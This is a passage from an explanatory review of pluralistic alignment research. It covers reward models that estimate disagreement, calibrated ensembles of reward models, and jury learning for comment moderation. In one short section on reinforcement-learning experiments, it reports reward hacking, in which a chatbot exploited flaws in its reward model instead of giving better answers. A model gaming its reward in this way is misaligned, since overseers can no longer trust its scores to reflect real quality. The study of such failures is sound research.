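To remove the ambiguities, Fang and colleagues add information about single answers. Suppose people say whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. The paper calls these two standards anchors and places them at fixed points on the score scale, τ₁ and τ₂, with τ₁ the lower. If an answer's scores follow a normal distribution, the share of people who put it above threshold k is

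qₖ = Φ((μ − τₖ) / σ)

Let zₖ be the value for which Φ(zₖ) = qₖ. This gives two equations:

μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂

Subtracting the second from the first removes μ and leaves τ₂ − τ₁ = σ(z₁ − z₂). Therefore

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

In this example, the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84.1% of people find an answer acceptable and 15.9% find it excellent, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1. The spread is 2/2 = 1, and the mean is −1 + 1 × 1 = 0. If another answer is acceptable to 69.1% and excellent to 30.9%, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5. Its spread is 2/1 = 2, and its mean is −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0. The two answers are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the second.

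A single threshold would not be enough to determine both the mean and the spread. If we know only that 84.1% of people find an answer acceptable, then (μ + 1)/σ = 1, which is true for a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, but also for a mean of 1 and a spread of 2.

The thresholds of −1 and 1 are a convention, and using −10 and 10 instead would make every spread ten times as large. The anchors put all requests on the same scale, provided that people mean the same thing by "acceptable" whether the subject is cooking or history.

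The solution also assumes that ratings follow a bell curve. Suppose half of all people rate a joke 5 and the other half rate it −5. Then 50% rate it above −1 and 50% rate it above 1, so z₁ and z₂ are both zero, and the formula divides by zero. A model would presumably output a very large spread, which would correctly flag the joke as divisive but would not show that there are two camps or how far apart they are.

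*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the bell curve by predicting a probability for each of several levels of quality, as the categorical version of distributional preference learning does. The paper shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of this general approach. In Bradley–Terry, every answer's scores follow a curve of the same shape and width (the Gumbel distribution) and only the curve's position can change, so the model assumes that people disagree equally about every answer.

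A reward model with discrete levels can represent two camps of raters, but comparisons depend only on which level is higher, so they don't determine how far apart the levels are. The levels could be 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 100 without changing any prediction. Chen and colleagues therefore also use coarse labels, such as good, normal and bad, to show which part of the scale an answer belongs in.

### One scorer instead of many people

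The mathematics assumes that the thresholds measure how a population divides. In a simulation, Fang and colleagues drew the anchor labels at random from each answer's true score distribution, and their model recovered both the means and the spreads. It still outperformed the ordinary mean-and-spread model when they corrupted 40% of the labels.

Their experiments on real answers instead derived labels from a single model's score for each answer. The model was either Skywork, an existing reward model, or one of two DeepSeek language models acting as a judge. Answers in the top quarter counted as above both thresholds, those in the bottom quarter as below both, and the rest as in between. The labels therefore reflected no variation between people.

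This changes what the spread means, because any spread that the anchors support mostly reflects the network's uncertainty about Skywork's rating. If the network could predict that rating perfectly, every share would be 0 or 1, the formula for σ would no longer apply, and training would favour a small spread. For example, if an answer has a mean of 0 and Skywork rates it between thresholds of −1 and 1, the anchor loss is 0.96 for a spread of 2, 0.38 for a spread of 1 and 0.05 for a spread of 0.5. If half of all people love an answer and half hate it but Skywork rates it as average, the anchors push its spread down. The human votes can push it up, and the researchers gave the anchor loss only a tenth of the votes' weight.

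Zhang and colleagues report that HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately, so the shares who gave it at least 2 and at least 4 could have served as anchors. MultiPref's votes record whether a preference was slight or clear. That distinction would also have fixed the scale, because cut-points at 0.5 and 1.5 rule out doubling every score. Fang and colleagues treated slight and clear preferences the same, and did not compare their method with the graded model in *Diverging Preferences*.

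The DeepSeek judges' overall scores also favor one side in some of the raters' disagreements. The judges scored six qualities, and the researchers' formula gave completeness a weight of 20% and conciseness 10%. It therefore favors completeness over conciseness, even though length was the raters' most common cause of disagreement.

### Better scores on one test, worse on another

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3, and PersonalLLM. They converted the votes to soft labels and discarded all pairs that split 50–50, the most evenly disputed cases. PersonalLLM's votes come from ten reward models rather than human raters.

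The table gives the accuracy on two benchmarks of Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on MultiPref. RewardBench consists of pairs in which one answer is labelled as better, and PPE-P records which of two chatbot answers real users preferred.

| Reward model | RewardBench, 3B | PPE-P, 3B | RewardBench, 8B | PPE-P, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 72.6% | 60.4% |
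| Bradley–Terry, hard labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 69.0% | 59.9% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 56.3% | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.1% | 61.0% |

With anchors from the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the 3B model scored 78.4% on RewardBench, so all three anchored models did better there than the models without anchors. But with Skywork anchors, the 3B model was the worst in the table at predicting real users' choices, three points below plain soft labels. The 8B model did not have this problem, though its advantage over soft labels on PPE-P was less than one point. When the 8B model was trained on HelpSteer2, anchors made little difference: it scored between 87.6% and 88.8% on RewardBench with them and 88.2% without.

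A likely reason for the gains on RewardBench is that the anchors pass on the scorer's knowledge. Skywork scores 93.1% on that benchmark, far above any of the models trained on MultiPref. Coarse labels from such a scorer would probably also improve a single-score reward model, but Fang and colleagues did not train one on the same labels. Copying the scorer can't fully explain the gains, because the 8B model with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better than that judge's own 81.7%. Still, the results don't show that separating quality from disagreement caused the improvement.

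Soft labels had a clearer benefit for calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. On PPE-P, the 3B model trained on MultiPref's soft labels scored 0.236, while the one trained on hard labels scored 0.295, which is worse than always predicting 50%.

### Training a chatbot and choosing its judge

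Fang and colleagues also used the MultiPref reward models to improve the answers of a 1B Llama chatbot. In one test, the chatbot wrote up to 64 answers to each of 500 requests, and a reward model picked the best. In the other, they trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning on 20,000 requests. They then evaluated the results with UltraRM-13b, another reward model.

The anchored models chose better answers by this standard, and their scores stayed high throughout reinforcement learning. With hard labels or the unanchored mean-and-spread model, the judge's scores soon fell. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, meaning that the chatbot learned to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers. The soft-label Bradley–Terry model did not show the same rapid decline, so keeping the vote shares may itself offer some protection.

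Ranking answers by a low quantile of their predicted scores also raised the ratings UltraRM gave to the chosen answers. The paper concludes that penalising uncertainty makes the choice more reliable. That may well be true of answers the reward model can't score accurately. But UltraRM gives each answer a single score, which can't show that an answer delights a fifth of users and bores the rest. If UltraRM's scores reflect the majority's taste, discarding that answer looks like an improvement.

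Reinforcement learning probably made the minority's position worse in any case. The penalty weight was 0.02. If the scores were used without adjustment and the two answers started out equally likely, a score gap of 0.1 would make the optimal policy choose the higher-scoring answer about 148 times as often as the other. Training usually stops before that point, but it moves in that direction. Estimating the spread more carefully doesn't change this, because the chatbot is trained only on the mean.

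None of the measures in these experiments would have detected the loss. RewardBench and PPE-P each count one answer per pair as correct, and UltraRM scores every reply by the same preferences. A more relevant test would use MultiPref's individual votes to find people who sided with the minority on requests that split the raters, then ask them to compare the chatbot's answers to those requests from before and after training.

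## Several reward models that together match the vote shares

An ordinary reward model gives a chatbot one score to maximise, so the chatbot learns to favour one answer even if the model also predicts disagreement well. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train several reward models on the same anonymous votes and give each one a weight. For the novelist's request, some would prefer the blunt answer and others the gentle one. Developers can train a separate chatbot on each reward model to try to avoid preference collapse, in which a single chatbot virtually disregards the minority.

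### Counting reward models as votes

Each reward model counts as a vote for whichever answer it scores higher, and the size of the score gap makes no difference. The set's predicted vote share for answer a over answer b is the total weight of the models that prefer a:

p̂(a, b) = Σ αⱼ × 1[rⱼ(a) > rⱼ(b)]

Here αⱼ is the weight of model j, and the weights add up to 1. The term in brackets equals 1 if model j gives a the higher score and 0 otherwise. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, p̂ equals the share of raters who prefer a. Halpern and colleagues measure the error on a pair by the squared difference between p̂ and that share. They call a set ε-pairwise calibrated if the average error over typical requests and pairs of answers from the starting chatbot is at most ε.

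Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B.

| Reward models, equally weighted | Models that prefer A | Predicted share | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 2 | 66.7% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 0 |

With unequal weights, two models would be enough for this pair, one with a weight of 0.7 and the other with 0.3.

A single Bradley–Terry model can also predict 70%, with a score gap of 0.85, but under this definition it counts as one vote for A. Halpern and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the chatbot nearly always gives the higher-scoring answer if the penalty for departing from its starting behaviour is small. The approximation gets worse with a larger penalty. Suppose the model with weight 0.7 scores A 1 point higher, the model with weight 0.3 scores B 1 point higher, and both answers start out equally likely. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the two chatbots together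 give A 70% of the time, so the minority keeps its share, whereas the same small penalty wiped it out under one reward model. With a penalty weight of 1, they give A only 59% of the time.

A set of reward models can also match vote shares that no single score per answer can match. In the earlier example about paying for college, the best Bradley–Terry scores missed the vote share for A against B by 18 percentage points. Two reward models that use the raters' two rankings (A, B, C and B, C, A), weighted 0.6 and 0.4, match the vote shares for all three pairs exactly.

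### How many models it takes

A perfectly calibrated set always exists, since developers could in principle have one reward model for every rater. Far fewer are enough for a single request. With m possible answers, some set of m(m − 1)/2 + 1 models matches every vote share, so 11 models are enough for five answers.

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding such a set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as the number of answers grows, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Part of the difficulty is that some combinations of vote shares can't come from people with consistent rankings. Suppose 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of those three preferences, so the shares can add up to at most 200%, but these add up to 210%. This check is easy with three answers, but the proof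 shows that a fast check for any number of answers would also give a fast way to order a list of items so that it contradicts as few given pairwise statements as possible, which is also known to be NP-hard.

Approximate calibration needs few models. If we draw k raters at random and build a reward model for each that copies their preferences, the models act like an opinion poll of k people. The expected squared error on a pair is then p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share, and this is at most 1/(4k). At least one set of k models must do as well as the average, so 1/(4ε) models, rounded up, are enough for a squared error of ε, averaged over pairs. For example, 25 models are enough for an error of 0.01, however many raters there are.

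A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points. With eight models, the theorem guarantees only that the squared error is at most 0.031, or a typical miss of about 18 points. Reducing the miss to 5 points takes 100 models. The theorem also guarantees only that a good set of models exists. Building one by copying raters would require each rater's preferences on every pair, which anonymous votes don't supply.

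The average error can be low even when the reward models completely ignore a minority's preferences. Suppose 30% of people differ from the rest on one request in ten, and everyone agrees on the other nine. A single reward model that always sides with the majority has an average error of 0.009, so it meets the 0.01 standard even though the minority never gets the answer it prefers on the requests where the two groups differ.

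Having few raters per pair adds error to the measurement. If the true split is 70–30 and only four people vote, even a perfect set of reward models will have an average squared error of 0.0525 against the observed share. Halpern and colleagues prove that this extra error is the same for every set, so developers can still use the observed votes to compare sets. They also prove that a set's measured error approaches its true error plus this constant as the number of pairs grows, though larger sets and more flexible reward models need more data.

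### When is an outlier just a minority?

A well-calibrated set could include a reward model that favours answers most people would find appalling. To identify such models, Halpern and colleagues calculate a disagreement score, the chance that the model and a randomly chosen rater prefer different answers to a random request. A model is an outlier if its score exceeds

β × (the lowest possible score) + (β + 1)√ε

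where β is a number of at least 2 that the developer chooses. Micha, in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, a set of lecture slides by one of the paper's authors, describes outliers as rankings with a much worse Kemeny score than the best ranking. The Kemeny score counts how many of the voters' pairwise preferences a ranking contradicts, so both definitions measure unpopularity.

The pruning procedure removes the models furthest from the set's combined predictions, up to 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. It requires no further votes. If the set's error is ε before pruning, it is at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))² afterwards. The table shows this bound for a starting error of 0.01.

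| β | Weight the procedure may remove | Largest possible error afterwards, by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.21 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.12 |
| 11 | 10% | 0.04 |

At β = 2 the theorem guarantees nothing, because a squared error can't exceed 1 and the procedure may remove the whole set. At β = 3 the bound is still weaker than the 0.25 guaranteed by predicting a 50–50 split on every pair. At β = 11 the bound is useful, but the cut-off for outliers is above 1, so no model can be an outlier.

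Pruning can remove a legitimate minority, such as the low-income students in the Pell Grant case. Suppose the only question is whether to mention the grant, and a perfectly calibrated set gives a weight of 0.8 to a model that favours omitting it and 0.2 to one that favours including it. Their disagreement scores are 0.2 and 0.8. With β = 3.5, the cut-off is 0.7, so the second model is an outlier. With β = 5, the cut-off is 1 and the second model is not an outlier, but the procedure still removes it because its weight is less than 25% and it is the furthest from the set's predictions. After the removal, the error is 0.04, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.0625.

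The students are less likely to count as outliers if people disagree about many other things. Suppose the grant matters in one request out of ten, and people split 70–30 on the other nine for unrelated reasons. The lowest possible disagreement score is then 0.29. A model that matches the majority on everything except the grant scores 0.35, which is too close to 0.29 for the model to count as an outlier at any permitted β.

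Halpern and colleagues want to exclude models that reward behaviour most raters would strongly reject, but the disagreement score doesn't measure how strongly raters feel or why. A model that ranks the grant highest and one that ranks a conspiracy theory highest get the same disagreement score if 20% of raters want each. It seems better to read the answers a model ranks highest and exclude it for a stated reason, such as harm to others, than to exclude it for being unpopular.

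### Training each model on what the others miss

Finding the best set directly is impractical, so Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time. They train the first on the vote shares, minimising the squared difference between each share and the probability implied by the model's score gap. They train each later model on the residual, which is the actual share minus the share predicted by the existing set. They then recalculate all the weights to fit the training data as well as possible.

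Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, the first answer listed, and the first model also scores A higher. The set predicts 100%, so the residual is −0.3. The new model's output has to be between 0 and 1, so the closest it can get to −0.3 is 0, which means a strong preference for B. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 then brings the error to zero.

This can go wrong on pairs that the set already predicts correctly. If all raters prefer A and the first model does too, the residual is 0. The best output for the second model is then also 0, so it learns to prefer the answer that all raters rejected. Training on each pair in both orders avoids this, because the best compromise between the two targets is a tie, but it still doesn't train the second model to prefer A. Halpern and colleagues describe each reward model as a coherent viewpoint, but the later models are corrections to the earlier ones and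 needn't resemble any actual person's tastes.

The paper gives two accounts of which parameters this training changes. According to the main text, the researchers keep the underlying language model fixed and train only a new output layer, but according to the appendix, they adjust every parameter. Eight output layers on one shared network take up little more space than a single reward model, while eight fully retrained networks take up eight times as much.

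### Beating the best decisive model

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from versions of Llama-3-8B. People supplied the votes in every dataset except PersonalLLM, where the raters are reward models. Reddit TL;DR contains comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers kept only the comparisons with at least two raters.

They compared the sets' errors on unseen requests with the lowest error any single decisive model could have. If the majority's share is p, a model that picks the majority's answer has an error of (1 − p)². They averaged this over all pairs, as though one model had identified every majority correctly. No real model would do so well on unseen requests, so the comparison favors the single model in that respect. On all four datasets, sets of two to four models had lower errors than this limit, and the gains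 tapered off at about six models.

Several reward models together can also beat the best decisive model without learning anything from the votes. Two equally weighted models that always disagree predict 50% for every pair of responses. Their error is (p − 0.5)², where p is the majority's share, and the best decisive model's error is (1 − p)². The first minus the second is p − 0.75, so the two models do better on any dataset where the majority's average share is below 75%.

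| Dataset | Pairs | Raters per pair | Average majority share | Error of always predicting 50%, compared with the best decisive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 0.09 higher |

The last column assumes that the unseen pairs resemble the whole dataset. If so, beating the limit on MultiPref shows very little, although the sets may have done much better than a constant 50%. The result on Reddit TL;DR is the strongest evidence that the method learned something, because the limit there is hard to beat without predicting which summaries most people prefer.

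A fairer comparison would be with one reward model whose predicted probabilities are read as vote shares, such as a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly trains a single language model to output the share of votes for each answer, using either ten votes on each of 5,000 requests or one vote on each of 50,000. The votes came from repeated queries to Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, so they measure one model's inconsistency rather than human disagreement. If a single model predicted the votes as accurately as a set of reward models, the set would be worth using only for the chatbots that developers can train with it, which the experiments didn't test.

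### Are the reward models different in a useful way?

To check that the reward models differed, Halpern and colleagues had each one rank 100 answers to each of 50 new requests. They compared the rankings by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. The average score between models was 0.15 for MultiPref, 0.20 for HelpSteer2, 0.26 for PersonalLLM and 0.40 for Reddit TL;DR. Two typical MultiPref models put about 58% of pairs in the same order. Some MultiPref models put most pairs in opposite orders, with scores as low as −0.33.

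The models clearly differ, but a low score is good only if their differences match differences between people. Models that ranked answers at random would also differ, and their score would average about 0. One check would be to train several reward models on identical data with different random starts and measure how much they disagree. Another would be to test whether any model in the set predicts individual raters' votes better than the majority vote does.

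The paper's sample answers suggest modest differences between the models. The first five models all chose cautious answers to a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, and these answers varied mainly in length and in how much they stressed spiritual value or historical evidence. The first and fifth models chose the same answer to a question about the most difficult sport to play. Halpern and colleagues selected these questions by hand.

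### Two populations with the same votes

Even a perfectly calibrated set of reward models can misrepresent people, because very different populations can cast the same pairwise votes. For example, suppose two populations rank three answers, A, B and C. In population 1, half of the people rank them A > C > B and the other half B > C > A. In population 2, a quarter of the people hold each of the rankings A > B > C, B > A > C, C > A > B and C > B > A.

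People split 50–50 on every pair of answers in both populations. But in population 1, C is a compromise that everybody ranks second, while in population 2 half the people rank it first and half rank it last. The table gives the share of people who would see their favourite if a chatbot showed two of the three answers.

| Answers shown | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 50% |
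| A and C | 50% | 75% |
| B and C | 50% | 75% |

A set of two reward models, one ranking the answers A, C, B and the other B, C, A, has zero error for either population. If the company's users are population 2, half of them like C best, but neither model would choose it. More pairwise votes wouldn't reveal the mistake. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same votes, and aim only to find one that fits.

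The votes do rule out some populations. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers it to each alternative, so A's share of favourites can't exceed its lowest vote share, which is 50% here. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows how to infer the possible populations from pairwise votes and trains a chatbot to answer roughly in proportion to them. In this example, though, anywhere from 0% to 50% of people could have C as their favourite.

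Also asking raters to choose their favourite of the three answers would distinguish the two populations, because population 1 would split 50–50 between A and B, while half of population 2 would choose C. Halpern and colleagues recommend collecting rankings or choices from larger sets for this reason, and An and Du cite work by Chidambaram and others, who also argue for going beyond two-way comparisons. Saravanan and colleagues proved that two-way votes can't separate indifference from lasting disagreement. So if raters find two answers equally good and pick at random, a calibrated set of reward models will also represent them as two opposed camps.

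### Showing several answers, letting users choose, or sampling

A calibrated set doesn't determine which answer a user receives. Halpern and colleagues suggest three options, based on the forms of pluralism defined in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). The options differ greatly in what they offer a minority. Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A, 30% prefer B, and the set includes models for both.

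Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. The 30% always see B alongside A, and the chatbot doesn't have to identify them. Low-income students would always hear about the Pell Grant, but everyone else would get a longer answer. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers might require a minimum level of public support, so B would appear at a threshold of 25% but not 35%. A low threshold can create false balance by making a fringe view look as credible as a well-supported one, so they propose stating how much support each answer has.

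Showing every answer also gives people more to read and, with a set of chatbots, requires running all of them. Halpern and colleagues mention merging the answers into one consensus statement, but that could weaken B or leave it out. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several viewpoints, which avoids running several chatbots. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, suggest showing several answers when preferences are legitimately contested. That seems a sensible limit, since few people who ask for a recipe want several versions of it.

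Steerable pluralism means adapting the answer to a stated value or perspective. If users could pick the chatbot that suits them, the 30% could get B every time without reading A, and a 3% minority with a suitable model would do equally well. But the models come without labels, so developers would have to work out and describe what each one favours. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can stereotype the people they refer to. Developers also have to decide which perspectives to allow.

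A user who chooses one model for everything may also find that none fits well, because anonymous votes don't show which preferences go together. Suppose half of all users want blunt advice and football jokes, and the other half want gentle advice and opera jokes. One blunt model that tells opera jokes and one gentle model that tells football jokes would together match every vote share, since each question splits 50–50. But every user would get only half of what they want, whichever model they chose. Jury learning uses data that identify each rater, which would reveal the mismatch.

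Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population would. The system picks a chatbot at random for each request, with probabilities equal to the weights. The 30% of users who want B then get it only 30% of the time, as do the 70% who want A. As with the novelist's two answers, fewer users get what they want than if everyone got A (58% instead of 70%). For people who need B, this is better than never getting it, but it still serves them poorly. If the system instead picked a chatbot once for each user, 30% of the minority would always get B and the rest never would.

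Random selection has better uses. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating a population, such as when testing a survey before sending it out, and report early evidence that standard alignment training makes models worse at this. Halpern and colleagues suggest creative work, where variety is valuable in itself. They doubt that this approach is appropriate for highly sensitive questions, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

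All three options also depend on which population the 30% refers to. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that still uses these three forms, recommends that researchers state whether they are measuring success against a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. Users who prefer B could make up 30% of raters worldwide but 60% in their own country, where sampling by the worldwide weights would still produce B only 30% of the time.

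## Jury learning for comment moderation

A set of reward models trained on anonymous votes can match every vote share without showing which people disagreed. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) instead used records of who gave each rating to train a model that predicts how each rater would score a new comment. A moderator chooses what kinds of raters sit on the jury, and the system averages the jurors' predicted scores to decide whether the comment is toxic.

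The data consist of 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, from a pool of 17,280 raters. Each rater scored at least 20 comments on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, two raters who see the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time.

### Predicting one rater's score

The task resembles predicting how someone would rate a film. A film service can usually draw on other people's ratings of the same film, but a moderation system has to handle comments that nobody has rated. Gordon and colleagues therefore combined a recommender system with a language model that processes the comment's text.

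The system represents its inputs as embeddings, lists of numbers that training adjusts until they are useful for prediction. The content embedding comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets. Group embeddings cover the rater's gender, race, age, education, politics, parenthood and whether religion matters to them. The system learns each group embedding from everyone in that group, which helps when a rater has scored only 20 comments. Each rater also has an individual embedding that captures how they differ from others in the same groups.

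A deep and cross network, a design from recommender systems, combines the three inputs. Its cross layers multiply features together, so the effect of a comment's subject can depend on who is reading it. A comment that mocks churchgoers might raise the predicted score only for religious raters, and the individual embedding might lower it again for a religious rater who has given similar jokes low scores. Ordinary network layers learn patterns that are less regular. The network predicts one rater's score for one comment, and training reduces the squared difference between that prediction and the rater's actual score.

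*Dealing with Disagreements* had already predicted individual raters' labels by treating each rater's labels as a separate task. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) lists the earlier paper's three designs: a separate model for each rater, one model that outputs all the raters' labels together, and a model with one head per rater, which Muhumuza and colleagues later tried on HateXplain. With only about 20 labels from most raters, each head would have little training data. Jury learning adds the group embeddings and, more importantly, lets someone choose whose predictions count.

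### Filling twelve seats

The moderator describes who should fill each of the jury's seats, normally twelve. A description can be as broad as "a woman" or as narrow as "a Black conservative woman", and a seat can also go to one particular rater. The system draws matching raters at random, predicts their scores and takes the mean. It repeats this for 100 juries, and the median of the 100 means is the verdict. If the task is to choose a label instead of a score, the system takes a majority vote within each jury.

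Suppose members of group A would rate a comment's toxicity at 0.7 on average, members of group B would rate it at 1.7, and a mean rating of 1 or more counts as toxic.

| Seats for A and B | Jury's mean score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | (9 × 0.7 + 3 × 1.7) / 12 = 0.95 | Not toxic |
| 8 and 4 | (8 × 0.7 + 4 × 1.7) / 12 = 1.03 | Toxic |

The system draws juries repeatedly because members of the same group also differ from each other. Suppose half of group B would score the comment 1.2 and the other half 2.2. With three seats for B, the jury's mean reaches 1 only if all three jurors come from the stricter half, which happens in one jury out of eight. A fourth seat raises that share to 69%, which changes the outcome. The system shows the share alongside the verdict, so the moderator can tell a close decision from a clear one.

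The median also protects against a few badly predicted jurors, since they affect only some of the 100 juries. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it is less effective against errors that affect most jurors in the same way.

### Changing the seats

The jury can change with the topic. In an example from Gordon and colleagues, six seats are permanent and the other six go to women if the comment contains the hashtag #metoo, or to Black raters if it contains #blm. A list of hashtags would miss most insults, so the researchers suggest sorting comments by topic automatically.

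The system can also search for a counterfactual jury, the smallest change in seats that would reverse the verdict. If group k has pₖ seats now and pₖ* in the new jury, the search minimises

Σ (pₖ − pₖ*)²

while keeping twelve seats in total and moving the mean to the other side of the threshold. For the jury of nine and three, the answer is eight and four. Each group's seats change by one, so the total is 2.

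Because the formula squares the change in each group's seats, the answer isn't always the jury with the fewest new members. Moving two seats from one group to another counts as 8 (2² + 2²), but moving three seats, each between a different pair of groups, counts as only 6 (1² for each of six groups). So when there are many groups, the answer could mislead a moderator who wants to know how many seats must change to flip the verdict.

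### Accuracy for individuals and for juries

Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on 5,000 comments held out of training. For comparison, they trained BERTweet in the usual way to give each comment a single score. The table shows the mean absolute error, the average distance between a rater's predicted and actual scores.

| Raters | One score per comment | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
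| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Some improvement was almost inevitable. If two raters give a comment 0 and 2, any single prediction has an average error of at least 1, while a model given each rater's identity can get both right. The result for a version with the group embeddings but without the individual ones is more informative. Group information reduced the error by 0.09, to 0.81, and individual information reduced it by another 0.20.

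The large gain for Black raters probably has to do with the racial make-up of the raters. On average, 74% of a comment's raters were white, so a model trained on the average rating learned mostly from white raters.

To test whole juries, Gordon and colleagues used 550 comments that had ten ratings each and treated the ten raters as the jury. Jury learning's predicted mean missed the actual mean by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. Much of the classifier's error could be due to chance in who rated each comment. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, a perfect prediction of the public's average would still miss the average of ten random people by about 0.30. Gordon and colleagues likewise attribute the gain to knowing who the ten were. Jury learning is better at predicting particular people, as intended, but that doesn't make it better at estimating public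 opinion. The juries were also just the people who happened to rate each comment, so the test provides little evidence about juries with an unusual composition.

### What moderators chose

In a trial with likely users, the researchers asked 18 Discord and Reddit moderators to each design a jury for an imaginary platform. The moderators saw sample comments and assigned the twelve seats by gender, race and politics. When analyzing the juries, the researchers excluded two moderators who had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

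Non-White raters held about nine of the twelve seats on the 16 remaining juries, 2.9 times their share of the dataset. Thirteen moderators said they had aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten had prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. The form may also have influenced them, because it listed seven racial categories and an even split would have given White jurors only one or two seats.

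These juries reversed the ordinary classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments on average. They tended to reverse decisions on divisive comments. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments where the decision changed and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

The change in jury composition may not have caused all of the reversals, because the comparison also changed the model. Two models with different training will disagree about some comments near the threshold even if they represent the same people, and those comments are probably more divisive too. Running the jury model with a jury that had the same makeup as the dataset's annotators would have isolated the effect of jury composition. The study also did not test whether any community's members preferred the new decisions.

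### Jurors who lose the vote

A jury makes the weight of each group explicit, but it still reduces twelve opinions to one. If ten jurors score a comment 0.3 and two give it the maximum of 4, the mean is 0.92 and the comment stays up. If the ten had scored it 0.5 instead, the mean would have been 1.08 and the comment would have been removed. A majority vote would have kept it up in both cases.

The choice between a mean and a majority vote therefore decides whether strong feelings count for more. In the Pell Grant case, with eight seats for group A and four for group B, the mean was 1.03 even though the A jurors scored the comment only 0.7 on average. If each A juror gave it less than 1, a majority vote would have gone the other way by eight to four.

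Gordon and colleagues try to keep dissenting jurors' views visible. Their interface shows each juror's predicted score and where that juror stands within the group's range of opinion. A human moderator can use this information to reconsider a verdict, but an automatic filter that acts only on the verdict does not use it.

### Consulting the people a comment targets

Juries that change with the topic depend on someone recognising whom a comment attacks. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) point out that the person choosing the jury may fail to recognise the target, or may choose jurors who will confirm their own opinion. They automate this step with two language models. The first, based on GPT-2, identifies the groups that a comment might harm. The second, based on RoBERTa, takes the comment and a written description of a rater, such as a white woman aged 55 to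 64 who thinks religion is very important, and predicts that rater's score. The system then uses the predictions for raters who belong to a targeted group.

Fleisig and colleagues tested this on the same toxicity data, using raters who had scored comments about their own group. Their model's error in predicting individual scores was 0.73, compared with 0.89 for a model that had only the text. Its error in predicting the average score among the targeted group's members was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for the text-only model.

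The system was less reliable at identifying the groups a comment targeted. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, it identified exactly the right groups for 58% and was at least partly right for 81%. For the remaining 19%, it would presumably have consulted the wrong people. Some comments also have no single target. If a comment accuses one group of harming another, both have a stake in the decision, and Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such cases less well.

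Their system also predicts how much members of the targeted group disagree with each other, so it does more than replace one majority with another. The researchers suggest sending contested comments to human moderators, which seems better than forcing a verdict if there are enough moderators to read them.

### How much demographics reveal

Reserving jury seats for women or conservatives makes sense only if group membership is related to how people judge comments. Group averages differ in some studies, but inferring what any one member thinks from an average is a mistake known as the ecological fallacy.

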